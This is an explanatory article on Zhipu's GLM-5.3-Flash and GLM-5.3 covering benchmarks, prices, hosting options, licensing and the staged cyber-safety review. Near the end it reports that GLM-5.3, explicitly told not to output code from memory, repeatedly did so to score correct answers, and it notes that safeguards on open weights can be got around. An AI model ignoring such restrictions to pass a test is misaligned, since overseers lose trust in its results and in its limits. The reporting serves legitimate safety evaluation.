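Version 4.3 raised the private share to 45% and replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the much harder version 4.0. Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5.3-Flash third among open-weights models, behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which both scored 44. It tied with GPT-5.6 Terra, which cost $1.40 per task. No model in the comparison was both better and cheaper than GLM-5.3-Flash. Its ranking is good evidence that its launch score wasn't just due to training on public tests, since a model that had memorized them should have fallen behind its rivals.

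Version 5 is a larger change. Artificial Analysis now weights knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge at a quarter each. The coding quarter includes FrontierCode 2.0, which tests changes to open-source software and gives no credit if the change fails any essential check. In the science quarter, agents carry out research tasks on the command line, and models solve a harder selection of the physics problems.

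GLM-5.3-Flash clearly beats Opus 4.8 on GDPval-AA, but Artificial Analysis has gradually removed that test from its index. Its weight fell from 20% in version 4.1.1 to 10% in version 4.3, and version 5 doesn't include it, although Artificial Analysis still runs it separately. AutomationBench, on which GLM-5.3-Flash also clearly beats Opus 4.8 in Zhipu's table, joined the index in version 4.3 with a weight of only 5%. Together, the two tests count for much less than GDPval-AA alone did at launch.

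Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de GLM-5.3-Flash* gives the model 28 points, compared with a median of 23 for open-weights models of similar size. At launch, the model scored 57 and the median was 29. Its lead has shrunk from 28 points to 5, which is a much weaker position even allowing for harder tests that compress the scores and newer models that raise the median.

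In version 5, GLM-5.3-Flash trails GLM-5.3 by four points, up from three, although the scores are now about half as high. The gap grew even though GLM-5.3-Flash has an advantage in this version: some tests give page images and picture questions to models that accept images, while GLM-5.3 receives only text. However, GLM-5.3 costs $5.01 per task, more than eight times as much as GLM-5.3-Flash. At its low effort setting, GLM-5.3 scores only 23, according to Artificial Analysis, so a customer who wants to save money is better off with GLM-5.3-Flash at full effort.

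GLM-5.3-Flash now costs over six times as much per task as in August, even though its list price is the same and it generated fewer tokens in total (124 million). The most likely reason is that the new tests contain longer agent tasks, which use more input because the agent resends its history at every step.

The model is also slow, taking 37.8 minutes per task through Zhipu's own service, compared with a median of 13.3 minutes for comparable models. The larger GLM-5.3 takes 26.5 minutes, even though it writes slightly more. Going by these totals, Zhipu serves the smaller model about a third more slowly per token, despite its lighter design. This fits Alderson's observation that Western hosts run the same weights faster.

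In mid-October, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the best American open-weights model on the index, with 26 points to GLM-5.3-Flash's 28. Small closed models had moved further ahead by November, when Meta's Muse Ember and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 both scored 36.

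## Prices, Cloudflare and other ways to run the model

Zhipu has one price list for China and another for customers abroad. 晚点LatePost reported the yuan prices at launch, along with prices for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the rival model Zhipu was targeting. The dollar prices for GLM-5.3 below come from Cloudflare, an American network company that runs both Zhipu models and charges the same rates as Zhipu.

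| Price per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, abroad | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.50 |
| GLM-5.3, abroad | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, China | 0.8 yuan | 0.23 yuan | 2.8 yuan |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, China, off-peak | 1.5 yuan | 0.05 yuan | 4.5 yuan |

At about 6.8 yuan to the dollar, Chinese customers pay roughly a fifth less than foreign ones for input and output, but slightly more for cached input.

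Zhipu halved its prices for the first two weeks. The discount ended at midnight on 9 September, Singapore time, according to *GLM-5.3-Flash pricing* (Adi, 2026). APIYI, which resells access to the model, gives the same deadline but charged full price from the start, so its customers paid twice as much as Zhipu's during those weeks. The comparison site ModelIndex listed Zhipu at full price on 12 October (*GLM 5.3 Flash API Pricing & Speed*, 2026), so the discount had ended by then.

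Zhipu also charges one cent for each web search, the same price as 20,000 output tokens. If an agent searches often, the searches can cost more than the model.

### What an agent session costs

Suppose a programmer's agent sends 2 million input tokens during a session, 90% of them cached, and writes 50,000 tokens. At the dollar prices above, the session costs:

| | GLM-5.3-Flash | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
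| 200,000 new input tokens | $0.030 | $0.280 |
| 1.8 million cached input tokens | $0.054 | $0.468 |
| 50,000 output tokens | $0.025 | $0.220 |
| Total | $0.109 | $0.968 |

Cached input makes up half of the GLM-5.3-Flash bill, even though it has by far the lowest price per token. Without caching, the session would cost about 33 cents, three times as much.

Output makes up less than a quarter of this bill, so Adi's advice to budget by the output price is poor for agents. Adi gives that advice because the model's reasoning is also billed at the output price. Even in Adi's own example, an assistant that handles 500 million input and 150 million output tokens a month, input and output each cost $75 at list price.

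### A tenth of GLM-5.3 and a fortieth of Opus 4.8

The session costs about a ninth as much on GLM-5.3-Flash as on GLM-5.3, so "a tenth" slightly understates the price for foreign customers. In China, Flash's input and output prices are exactly a tenth of GLM-5.3's if GLM-5.3 costs the same as GLM-5.2, which token-plan.pages.dev listed at 8 yuan for input and 28 yuan for output. At GLM-5.2's price of 2 yuan, cached input would cost about nine times as much on GLM-5.3 as on Flash.

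SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) calls the model "10 times more cost-efficient than its predecessor". That figure compares prices, though, which Zhipu can set without regard to its own cost per token.

The second slogan, "one-fortieth" of Opus 4.8, is vaguer. All About Industries puts it next to the list prices, while the news site Readhub, in *GLM-5.3-Flash*, applies it to the discounted ones. Anthropic charges $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.8. Zhipu's list price for output is a fiftieth of that, and its discounted launch price was a hundredth.

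For a whole session the gap is smaller, because Anthropic discounts cached input more steeply. If Opus 4.8 costs $5 for input and $0.50 for cached input, as earlier Opus models did, the session comes to

*0.2 × $5 + 1.8 × $0.50 + 0.05 × $25 = $3.15*

That is 29 times the list-price bill for GLM-5.3-Flash and 58 times the discounted one. A fortieth is roughly right, but a company that runs agents will probably save somewhat less.

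### When DeepSeek is cheaper

LatePost judged that GLM-5.3-Flash is cheaper than DeepSeek V4 Flash in most ordinary use. DeepSeek charges almost twice as much for new input, but less than a quarter as much for cached input. If a share *c* of the input is cached, the two models' input costs the same when

*0.8(1 − c) + 0.23c = 1.5(1 − c) + 0.05c*

which gives *c* ≈ 0.80. Above that, DeepSeek's input is cheaper. Its output is more expensive, so for a session like the one above the balance tips at about 84%. The next table gives the cost of that session in yuan for different cached shares:

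| Cached share of input | GLM-5.3-Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash, off-peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.74 | 3.23 |
| 50% | 1.17 | 1.78 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 95% | 0.66 | 0.47 |

GLM-5.3-Flash is much cheaper than DeepSeek for a person who uploads a new document with every question. DeepSeek is cheaper for coding agents, which usually read 90% or more of their input from the cache, even though Zhipu designed GLM-5.3-Flash for them.

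DeepSeek doubles its output price at peak times. If it doubles the other two prices too, the session with 90% cached input costs 1.23 yuan and Zhipu is clearly cheaper again. The comparison also assumes that both models need the same number of tokens for a task, which is rarely true.

### The price rises of summer 2026

Zhipu launched a cheap model at a time when Chinese companies were raising prices. A copy of its own price list from May, *Pricing*, shows how its flagships had become more expensive:

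| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | $0.60 | $2.20 |
| GLM-5 | $1.00 | $3.20 |
| GLM-5.1 | $1.40 | $4.40 |

Moonshot charged 100 yuan per million output tokens for Kimi K3 in July, more than three times its price for Kimi K2.6. In August DeepSeek raised the output price of V4 Pro from 6 to 13.5 yuan, the same 2.25-fold increase as for V4 Flash. It explained that computing power was scarce and that low prices would reduce its cash flow in the long run.

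Use of V4 Flash on OpenCode halved after the price increase, and LatePost concludes that demand is elastic. LatePost contrasts this with a leaked recording in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued that demand for intelligence is inelastic, meaning that it hardly responds to price.

The numbers are less clear than that. If half the output sells at 2.25 times the price, revenue from output is

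*0.5 × 2.25 ≈ 1.13*

times what it was. DeepSeek would have earned about 13% more from OpenCode's users and needed half the chips to do it. An economist would still call that demand slightly inelastic. The calculation leaves out input and covers only one platform, but for a company short of chips the increase looks like a sensible decision. It also left a lot of price-sensitive users looking for another model, and Zhipu launched one within weeks.

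Zhipu's price for GLM-5.3-Flash is low, but its earlier Flash models, GLM-4.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, were free. Customers who switch from those models have to start paying, though they get a far more capable model.

### The subscription

The GLM Coding Plan replaces payment per token with a weekly allowance of credits. Adi lists three personal plans:

| Plan | Monthly price | Credits per week |
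|---|---|---|
| Lite | $18 | 10,000 |
| Pro | $80 | about 60,000 |
| Max | $168 | about 140,000 |

A request costs half as many credits outside peak hours, which are 14:00 to 18:00 Singapore time on weekdays. In September, subscribers could also use the model through Zhipu's coding tool, ZCode, at night without spending credits.

According to Zhipu's *Model Overview*, a subscription allows three times as much use of GLM-5.3-Flash as of GLM-5.3. Customers who pay per token get about nine times as much use of GLM-5.3-Flash as of GLM-5.3 for the same money. A subscription is therefore a better deal for programmers who mostly use the larger model, and someone who needs only GLM-5.3-Flash should work out the cost per token before subscribing.

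### Cloudflare Workers AI

Cloudflare, best known for delivering and protecting websites, runs AI models in its data centres around the world through a service called Workers AI. Developers can call these models from their programs without renting or managing GPUs. Cloudflare (2026) added the small GLM-4.7-Flash to the service in February and advertised it as a way to run agents entirely on its network.

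Cloudflare's Workers AI hosted only smaller models for its first two years. It then added Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to AI Productivity's *Cloudflare Workers AI Adds Large Model Support, Launches with Kimi K2.5*. Cloudflare serves the model with its own inference engine, Infire, which splits operations across several chips and separates prefill from decode, as Zhipu's engine does.

Cloudflare offers GLM-5.3-Flash on Workers AI as `@cf/zai-org/glm-5.3-flash`. Its page for the model, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, lists the same prices as Zhipu: $0.15 for input, $0.50 for output and $0.03 for cached input. Customers need the Workers Paid plan or prepaid credits, although anyone can try the model in a browser without an account. The page has no launch date, but Adi quoted from it on 29 August, so Cloudflare had the model running within three days of its release.

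Cloudflare offers GLM-5.3-Flash with its full window of 1,048,576 tokens. It initially limited GLM-5.2 to 262,144 tokens, a quarter of that model's window, according to *Introducing GLM-5.2 on Workers AI*. Memory is a likely reason for the difference. At 16 bits, GLM-5.2 needs about 24 gigabytes of KV cache for a quarter of its window, while GLM-5.3-Flash needs only 12 for its whole window.

The page labels the model "Cloudflare-hosted", which means that Cloudflare runs its own copy of the weights on its own machines. Zhipu doesn't receive the prompts, and the weights are a file of numbers that can't send data to Zhipu. This matters to the firms that couldn't judge the Ox Alpha trial because they didn't know who was receiving their code. Because Zhipu's cluster of Chinese chips doesn't process these requests, Cloudflare's speed and price are not evidence for or against Zhipu's claims about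 those chips.

Cloudflare hasn't said which chips run GLM-5.3-Flash, or whether it uses Infire for this model too. The model page has no rules on how long Cloudflare keeps prompts. It lists an optional setting for storing outputs, but Workers AI copies the format of OpenAI's interface, so the setting may be there only because OpenAI's interface has it. A company with confidential code should look for the retention rules in its contract with Cloudflare.

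Cloudflare's page lists low, medium and high levels of reasoning effort. The model's own levels are low, high and max, and vLLM notes that Zhipu's published template treats any other value as max. If Cloudflare passes the setting on unchanged, a customer who chooses "medium" to save money gets the most expensive level.

### Thirty-five hosts in October

By 12 October, ModelIndex counted 35 providers of GLM-5.3-Flash. This selection adds the cost of the example session, with 2 million input tokens, 90% of them cached:

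| Host | Input | Cached | Output | Precision | Tokens per second | Session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamLake | $0.06 | $0.012 | $0.20 | 8-bit | 71 | $0.044 |
| Sail Research | $0.045 | $0.029 | $0.60 | 4-bit | 111 | $0.091 |
| Fireworks | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.50 | — | 158 | $0.109 |
| Zhipu | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.50 | 8-bit | 43 | $0.109 |
| OpenInference | $0.032 | $0.032 | $1.20 | 4-bit | 47 | $0.124 |
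| CoreWeave | $0.15 | $0.05 | $0.50 | 4-bit | 134 | $0.145 |
| Reka | $0.06 | $0.04 | $1.60 | — | 307 | $0.164 |

Running an agent costs more on OpenInference than on Zhipu, even though OpenInference has the lowest input price and ModelIndex lists it first as the best offer. OpenInference gives no discount for cached input and charges more than twice as much for output.

Speed may be worth more than the difference in price. Writing 50,000 tokens takes 19 minutes at Zhipu's speed and less than 3 at Reka's. The session costs five and a half cents more on Reka, which is very little to pay for saving 16 minutes of a programmer's time. However, Reka's context window is 262,000 tokens, a quarter of the full length.

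At least eight hosts run the model at 4 bits. Zhipu published it at 8, so these hosts have rounded its parameters further and may give worse answers, by an amount depending on the rounding method. A customer can check by running about a hundred tasks from real work on both a 4-bit and an 8-bit host. This would reveal a serious loss of quality but not a difference of one or two points.

Modal charges $0.45 for input, $0.09 for cached input and $1.50 for output to run Zhipu's original files, three times Zhipu's own prices. It also offers a version prepared by Nvidia at about a third of the cost. Having an agent review 100 proposed code changes, for example, costs $6.90 with Zhipu's version and $2.30 with Nvidia's. Nvidia's versions of other models often use fewer bits, and if this one does too, customers who choose Zhipu's version are paying more for higher precision.

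Some hosts sell other things separately:

- Doubleword is cheaper for customers who can wait. Its page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, offers delayed answers at $0.11 for input and $0.38 for output, and batch jobs at $0.08 and $0.25. This suits work like sorting a million old support tickets, where nobody is waiting for the result.
- CheaperInference charges about 60% more if the customer wants a guarantee that it won't keep any data.

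According to OpenRouter's *Z.ai*, customers can let OpenRouter pick the cheapest host for each request, the fastest, or one that balances price and speed. An agent's session should stay with one host, however, because the KV cache is in that host's memory. If the next request goes to another host, the new host has to process the whole conversation again at the full input price.

### The faster FlashX

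Zhipu launched a faster version, GLM-5.3-FlashX, in September. According to OpenRouter, it has the same architecture and size as GLM-5.3-Flash, so its speed of up to 200 tokens a second probably comes from how Zhipu serves it. Zhipu may be using smaller batches, which would also make each token more expensive to produce.

In Zhipu's May price list, output from the fast versions GLM-4.5-X and GLM-4.5-AirX cost about four times as much as output from the ordinary versions. If FlashX carries a similar premium, it will have trouble competing with hosts like Fireworks, which reached 158 tokens a second at the ordinary price. FlashX also wasn't part of the Coding Plan at the end of November.

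Zhipu has also trained a version for lawyers, GLM-5.3-FlashX-Legal, on tens of thousands of simulated legal tasks. On Harvey LAB, a test for legal agents, it met every criterion on 19.2% of tasks, compared with 6.7% for the model it is based on. A lawyer would still have to correct about four out of five documents.

### Running the model on one's own hardware

The published 8-bit files take up about 329 gigabytes. vLLM's standard command divides the model among eight GPUs, so each holds about 41 gigabytes of parameters. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for the cache. Four GPUs are enough if each has more memory than an H100, and vLLM's developers have tested this on Nvidia's H200 and newer chips and on AMD's MI355X.

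On four AMD chips, the server had room for the keys and values of 14.9 million tokens, or about 14 full windows. Each chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, of which the parameters take 82. If every chip keeps its own copy of the cache, the remaining 206 gigabytes allow just under 15 per window, including working memory. This is close to the 12 gigabytes calculated from the architecture and supports that figure.

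Smaller versions exist for people with less hardware:

| Version | Size | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 660 GB | Eight large GPUs |
| 8-bit, as published | 329 GB | Four to eight GPUs |
| 4-bit experts (Red Hat) | roughly 170–190 GB | Nvidia's Blackwell generation |
| 2-bit experts (community) | about 98 GB | Tested on four L40 cards |

The 4-bit size is an estimate based on the 304 billion parameters in the experts. Two bits allow only four values per parameter before scaling, so the smallest version probably loses considerable accuracy on long tasks, where one early mistake can cause errors in all the later steps.

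vLLM also publishes speeds for four of Nvidia's GB300 chips with prompts of 8,000 tokens. With specially written software for these chips, the median wait per token was 2.93 milliseconds for a single user and 12 milliseconds for 64 users at once. That works out to about 340 tokens a second for the single user, and 83 each, or 5,300 in total, for the 64. Even the shared server is nearly twice as fast per user as Zhipu's service was in October.

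Such a server pays off only if it is busy. Suppose the four chips rent for $24 an hour (a made-up price). To match Zhipu's price of 10.9 cents for the example session, the owner would have to run

*$24 / $0.109 ≈ 220*

sessions an hour. They would produce 11 million output tokens, or about 3,060 a second. The server would have to run day and night at more than half the speed vLLM measured with 64 users, and that leaves out the time it needs to read the prompts. A hospital might accept the extra cost to keep patient records in the building. A company that only wants cheap tokens should buy them from a host.

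A Hugging Face user ran the model on a machine with two small graphics cards, but it also had 768 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a 160-core server processor, far more than a typical home computer. The model's speed didn't drop with 200,000 tokens of context, which is the expected effect of its linear and sparse layers.

The weak point was reading prompts. After some tuning, the machine took 70 seconds to read 68,000 tokens, the average prompt length in the Ox Alpha trial. The software also couldn't reuse the cache between requests, so the machine had to reread the whole conversation at every step of an agent's task. The 40-step bug fix described earlier, which had 2.4 million input tokens, would need about 40 minutes of reading.

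vLLM supports Huawei chips as well. One configuration uses eight of the new Ascend 950PR. Another uses 32 of the older 910B in four servers, two for prefill and two for decode, with the same 8-bit W8A8 format as Zhipu's cluster. This gives outsiders a way to test Zhipu's boldest claim. Anyone with access to both kinds of hardware can run the model on Huawei's chips and on Nvidia's, measure the tokens per second and divide by the rental price. The result wouldn't include Zhipu's private improvements, so it would be a lower limit on what the Chinese chips can do.

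Many users had hoped for a smaller model. GLM-4.7-Flash has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and runs on a good home computer. In the discussion forum for the new model's files, people who had been waiting for a successor complained that a model ten times the size should not be called "Flash", and some feared that Zhipu had given up on small models. Others replied that DeepSeek also calls a model with 284 billion parameters "Flash", and that nobody can expect a model that runs on a home graphics card to be as capable as Opus 4.8.

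The critics have a point about the name. DeepSeek's Flash is about a sixth of the size of its flagship, and at the same ratio, Zhipu's Flash would have about 120 billion parameters. The name doesn't suit Zhipu's own service either, which in October was slower than most of the hosts ModelIndex had measured.

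## The MIT release and the safety review of GLM-5.3

Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August, the day it launched the model. It had announced the larger GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for about two weeks of safety testing, because that model had become unexpectedly good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

| | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 14 August | 26 August |
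| Weights | 25–28 August | 26 August |
| License | Zhipu's own, based on MIT | MIT |
| Cybersecurity scores from Zhipu | Three tests | None |
| Downloads by 2 September | 94,403 | 441,348 |

The download counts come from *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*, an article by the Italian technology company noze. The two weeks were due to end on 28 August, but noze says the larger model's weights came out on 25 August. Either way, the two sets of weights came out within days of each other. But anyone had been able to use Flash since 20 August, under the name Ox Alpha, while Zhipu was still reviewing GLM-5.3.

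### What the two licenses permit

The MIT license lets anyone use, copy, change, publish, distribute and sell the licensed files free of charge, as long as copies include the copyright notice and the text of the license. It excludes any warranty, so users bear the risk if the model makes a mistake. A company could retrain GLM-5.3-Flash on its own data, rename it and sell it without telling Zhipu.

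GLM-5.3's license follows the MIT text almost word for word and also spells out the right to run and fine-tune the model. It adds one condition for companies that sell access to the model or to fine-tuning. If such a company and its affiliates together took in more than $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months, it must pass a security review by Zhipu before any commercial use. Zhipu decides what the review covers and how it works. IntuitionLabs describes the clause the same way.

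There are two exceptions. One covers products in which the model is only part of a specific feature, and the other covers services that merely pass requests on to a model hosted elsewhere. Some invented cases show how this works:

| Company | Use of GLM-5.3 | Review? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company with $40 billion in revenue | Sells access to the model | Yes |
| The same company | Adds a writing aid to its email program | No |
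| Start-up with $5 million in revenue | Sells access to the model | No |
| Small AI host owned by a $200 billion retail group | Sells access to the model | Yes |

The threshold is based on company size, so it does little to prevent misuse. A start-up that doesn't screen its customers needs no review, and criminals wouldn't request one. The clause mainly gives Zhipu some control over the few giant cloud companies that could resell its flagship on a large scale, which may have been part of its purpose.

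noze points out that the clause keeps GLM-5.3 outside the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, because one kind of use depends on Zhipu's approval. For nearly everyone else, the license works like MIT. Flash has no such clause, so even the largest cloud company can sell access to it without asking.

### The scores that worried Zhipu

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone can misuse, and an exploit is code that does so. Finding the flaw is often easier than writing the exploit. A photo viewer might crash whenever it opens a damaged picture, but this is only a nuisance unless an attacker can use the crash to control what the program does next. Modern software has several layers of protection against that.

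Zhipu tested both skills. In CyberGym, an agent gets the source code of programs with known flaws and has to confirm each flaw by triggering an error. ExploitGym and ExploitBench test how well a model can turn flaws into working exploits. The scores for the two GLM models come from the GLM-5.3 model card, and those for Claude Mythos 5 come from the report by Baptista and Chen of Reuters, who describe Mythos 5 as a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, available only to vetted organisations.

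| Test | Tasks | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 1,507 | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | 869 | 29 solved | 105 solved | 181 solved |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | 869 | 39 solved | 130 solved | 247 solved |
| ExploitBench | 41 | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.3's 0.7-point lead over Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which made headlines, is only about half a standard error. Its improvement over GLM-5.2 is real, at about five standard errors. GLM-5.3 improved far more on the two exploit tests but still scored well below Mythos 5.

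The hours in ExploitGym aren't ordinary hours. Zhipu rescaled the time each model spent generating text using a standard speed for that model, which was 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. noze takes this to mean that all the models had the same number of tokens. Zhipu's footnote seems to describe something else. If the clock runs at each model's standard speed, two hours give GLM-5.3

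*2 × 3,600 × 115 = 828,000 tokens*

but Kimi K3 only 288,000. Kimi K3 would need almost six hours to write as much. So the fairer comparison is between GLM-5.3 after two hours, with 105 tasks solved, and Kimi K3 after six, with 70. GLM-5.3 still wins, but by much less than the two-hour scores of 105 and 36 suggest.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Zhipu still calls the model's cyber capability "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than expected as the company scaled up post-training. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the unplanned part was how much the model improved at exploiting flaws.

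### What the review involved

Zhipu announced that it would release GLM-5.3 in stages. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED article that ChinaTechNews republished, quotes the company: "Selected security partners will first evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings." Full access would follow two weeks later, after Zhipu had finished its assessments and strengthened the safeguards.

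Baptista and Chen list the protections that Zhipu said it had added. Most of them depend on Zhipu running the model:

| Protection | Does it come with the downloaded weights? |
|---|---|
| Systems that screen risky requests | No |
| Monitoring of the model's work | No |
| Training the model to reject malicious tasks | Yes, until someone modifies the model |
| "Trusted access" to the most sensitive functions for verified users only | No |

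The right-hand column is inferred from how such protections usually work. A company that hosts the model could build its own screening and monitoring, but GLM-5.3's license doesn't seem to require this.

It is less clear who took part in the review. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security teams: Qi An Xin, Venustech, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, DarkNavy, CyberKunlun and Cloudbreak. They worked with Zhipu on trials that found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Zhipu published those results at launch, so the trials must have preceded the two-week delay, but some or all of the same teams may also have taken part in the review. Engineers at the web-hosting company Vercel also had early access and tested the model as a tool for finding bugs in websites.

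Zhipu doesn't seem to have published the results of the review. The model card has benchmark scores and detailed notes on how Zhipu obtained them, but nothing on what the partners tested, what they found or what Zhipu changed as a result. It also gives no standard the model had to meet, so an outsider can't tell whether any finding would have stopped the release. If noze's date is right, the review took eleven days.

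Later tests suggest that the review didn't make the model noticeably worse at writing exploits. Zhipu's ExploitBench score from before the review is equivalent to 8.7 points out of 16, and outside testers have since measured between 8.3 and 9.8. Any changes Zhipu made were probably to the safeguards.

Zhipu repeated the practice with GLM-5.4 in November, this time holding back access through its own API as well as the weights.

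### Outside tests with ExploitBench

Three outside organisations ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3. The benchmark's 41 tasks use known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript in web pages. The agent submits code to a scoring tool, which runs it and records what it achieved. Scoring has five levels, and full control over what V8 executes earns all 16 points.

日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) gives results from two assessments, one published by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 17 September and the other by Japan's AI Safety Institute on 30 October.

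| Tester | Attempts per task | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Three, with the results combined | 8.70 | 3.90 |
| CAISI | Three, of which the best counts | about 9.8 | — |
| Japan's institute | One | 8.34 | 3.37 |

A model does better with three attempts. If it can solve a task 30% of the time, it will solve it at least once in three attempts with a probability of

*1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%*

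Japan's institute gave the model only one attempt per task and still got nearly the same score as Zhipu, so Zhipu doesn't appear to have exaggerated its result.

The institute nearly published the opposite result, that GLM-5.3 was much less dangerous than the older GLM-5.2. In the first run, GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61 points, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so any exploit it wrote there earned nothing. The institute then changed three settings, including whether the software sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each step. In the new run, GLM-5.3 submitted something for every task and its score rose almost fourteenfold. The institute couldn't determine how much each setting contributed.

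With the right settings, GLM-5.3 reached the top level on eight tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none. In seven of the eight, GLM-5.3 had full control over what V8 executed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm about open models might be exaggerated, partly because Kimi K3 had never gained such control in tests by the American and British institutes in July. That argument is weaker now that an open model has done so. GLM-5.3 is still a long way behind the best closed models, which averaged 20 tasks in those tests with their safeguards off.

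All 41 tasks cost an estimated $679 in fees, or about $17 each, which is cheap compared with a security expert's time.

The institute describes several limits on what the results show. It ran V8 on its own, while a real browser isolates V8 behind further protections, so controlling V8 doesn't amount to taking over someone's computer. The flaws were also public, and GLM-5.3's training data may have included descriptions of them, or even finished exploits, so the test doesn't show that the model can find and exploit an unknown flaw. But attackers can give an open model better tools and more attempts than a tester does, so a low score doesn't prove that a model is harmless.

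### Anthropic's comparison with its own model

Anthropic published its assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on 29 September. It compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners five months earlier. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026). The 410 attempts were probably ten at each of the 41 tasks.

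These are rates of 12.2% and 13.7%. The standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points if every attempt is independent, and probably more because the attempts share the same 41 tasks. The test therefore shows no clear difference between the two models on these tasks.

The press sometimes left out the word "Preview". For example, the headline *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) could give readers the impression that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Anthropic's best model. But GLM-5.3 had caught up with the Mythos model of five months earlier, and Anthropic had since released Mythos 5, which scored far higher than GLM-5.3 in Zhipu's own table.

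Anthropic is a competitor that sells access to closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments consider open models dangerous. But its capability results agree with those of the government institutes, which have no product to sell. Anthropic and the security firm Irregular both found that GLM-5.3's built-in safeguards do little to prevent misuse.

### Irregular's simulated networks

The firm Irregular tested the published model on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, a broader test than single exploits (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In each attack, the model had to plan a series of steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed.

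GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), but the two assessments didn't use identical scenarios.

Irregular also examined how the model found flaws that testers had deliberately added to open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed, code the model remembered from training contributed to the result. The model could compare a program with the original version it remembered and look for the line that had changed. The rules didn't prohibit this, but it makes the test less informative about how well the model would find flaws in a company's private code, which the model was not trained on.

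In another test, the researchers explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. A test that scores only the answers wouldn't detect this. The behavior also matters in harmless uses of the model, because an agent that ignores one restriction may ignore others, such as an instruction to leave a customer database alone. Irregular advises companies to check how reliably the model follows restrictions before they give it more access.

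### How far open models are behind

Several organisations have translated their results into a time lag behind the best closed models:

| Organisation | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The first row comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which adds that the lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The last row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The estimates use different tests, so the difference between four months and seven may not mean much. In every estimate, the lag is far longer than Zhipu's two-week delay.

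### The dispute over releasing the weights

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, welcomed the delay. He told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying an open-weights release before. He took the delay as a sign that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open models.

Critics reply that a delay can't protect weights once they are public. Safeguards are harder to enforce when people can download a model, change it and combine it with other tools. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, had already said in July that users who run GLM-5.2 themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists misuse in tests.

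Zhipu doesn't dispute this. It acknowledged in its launch post on X that it couldn't control how people modify or use the model after the release. But it argues that defenders need the model too. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote. "It must also have an open shield." In Zhipu's view, tools like Mythos shouldn't be reserved for the partners of a few closed companies, because small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software also have to protect their code. The company promised to audit selected open-source projects and give their developers access to a model for defensive work.

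A delay can still be useful if defenders get the model first and use the time to fix the flaws it finds. Anthropic's restricted programme for Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing, did this on a larger scale. Its members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and had five months before Anthropic reported that an open model had caught up. Two weeks is very little time for the developers of an operating system to confirm a flaw, write a fix and test it, and for millions of users to install the update.

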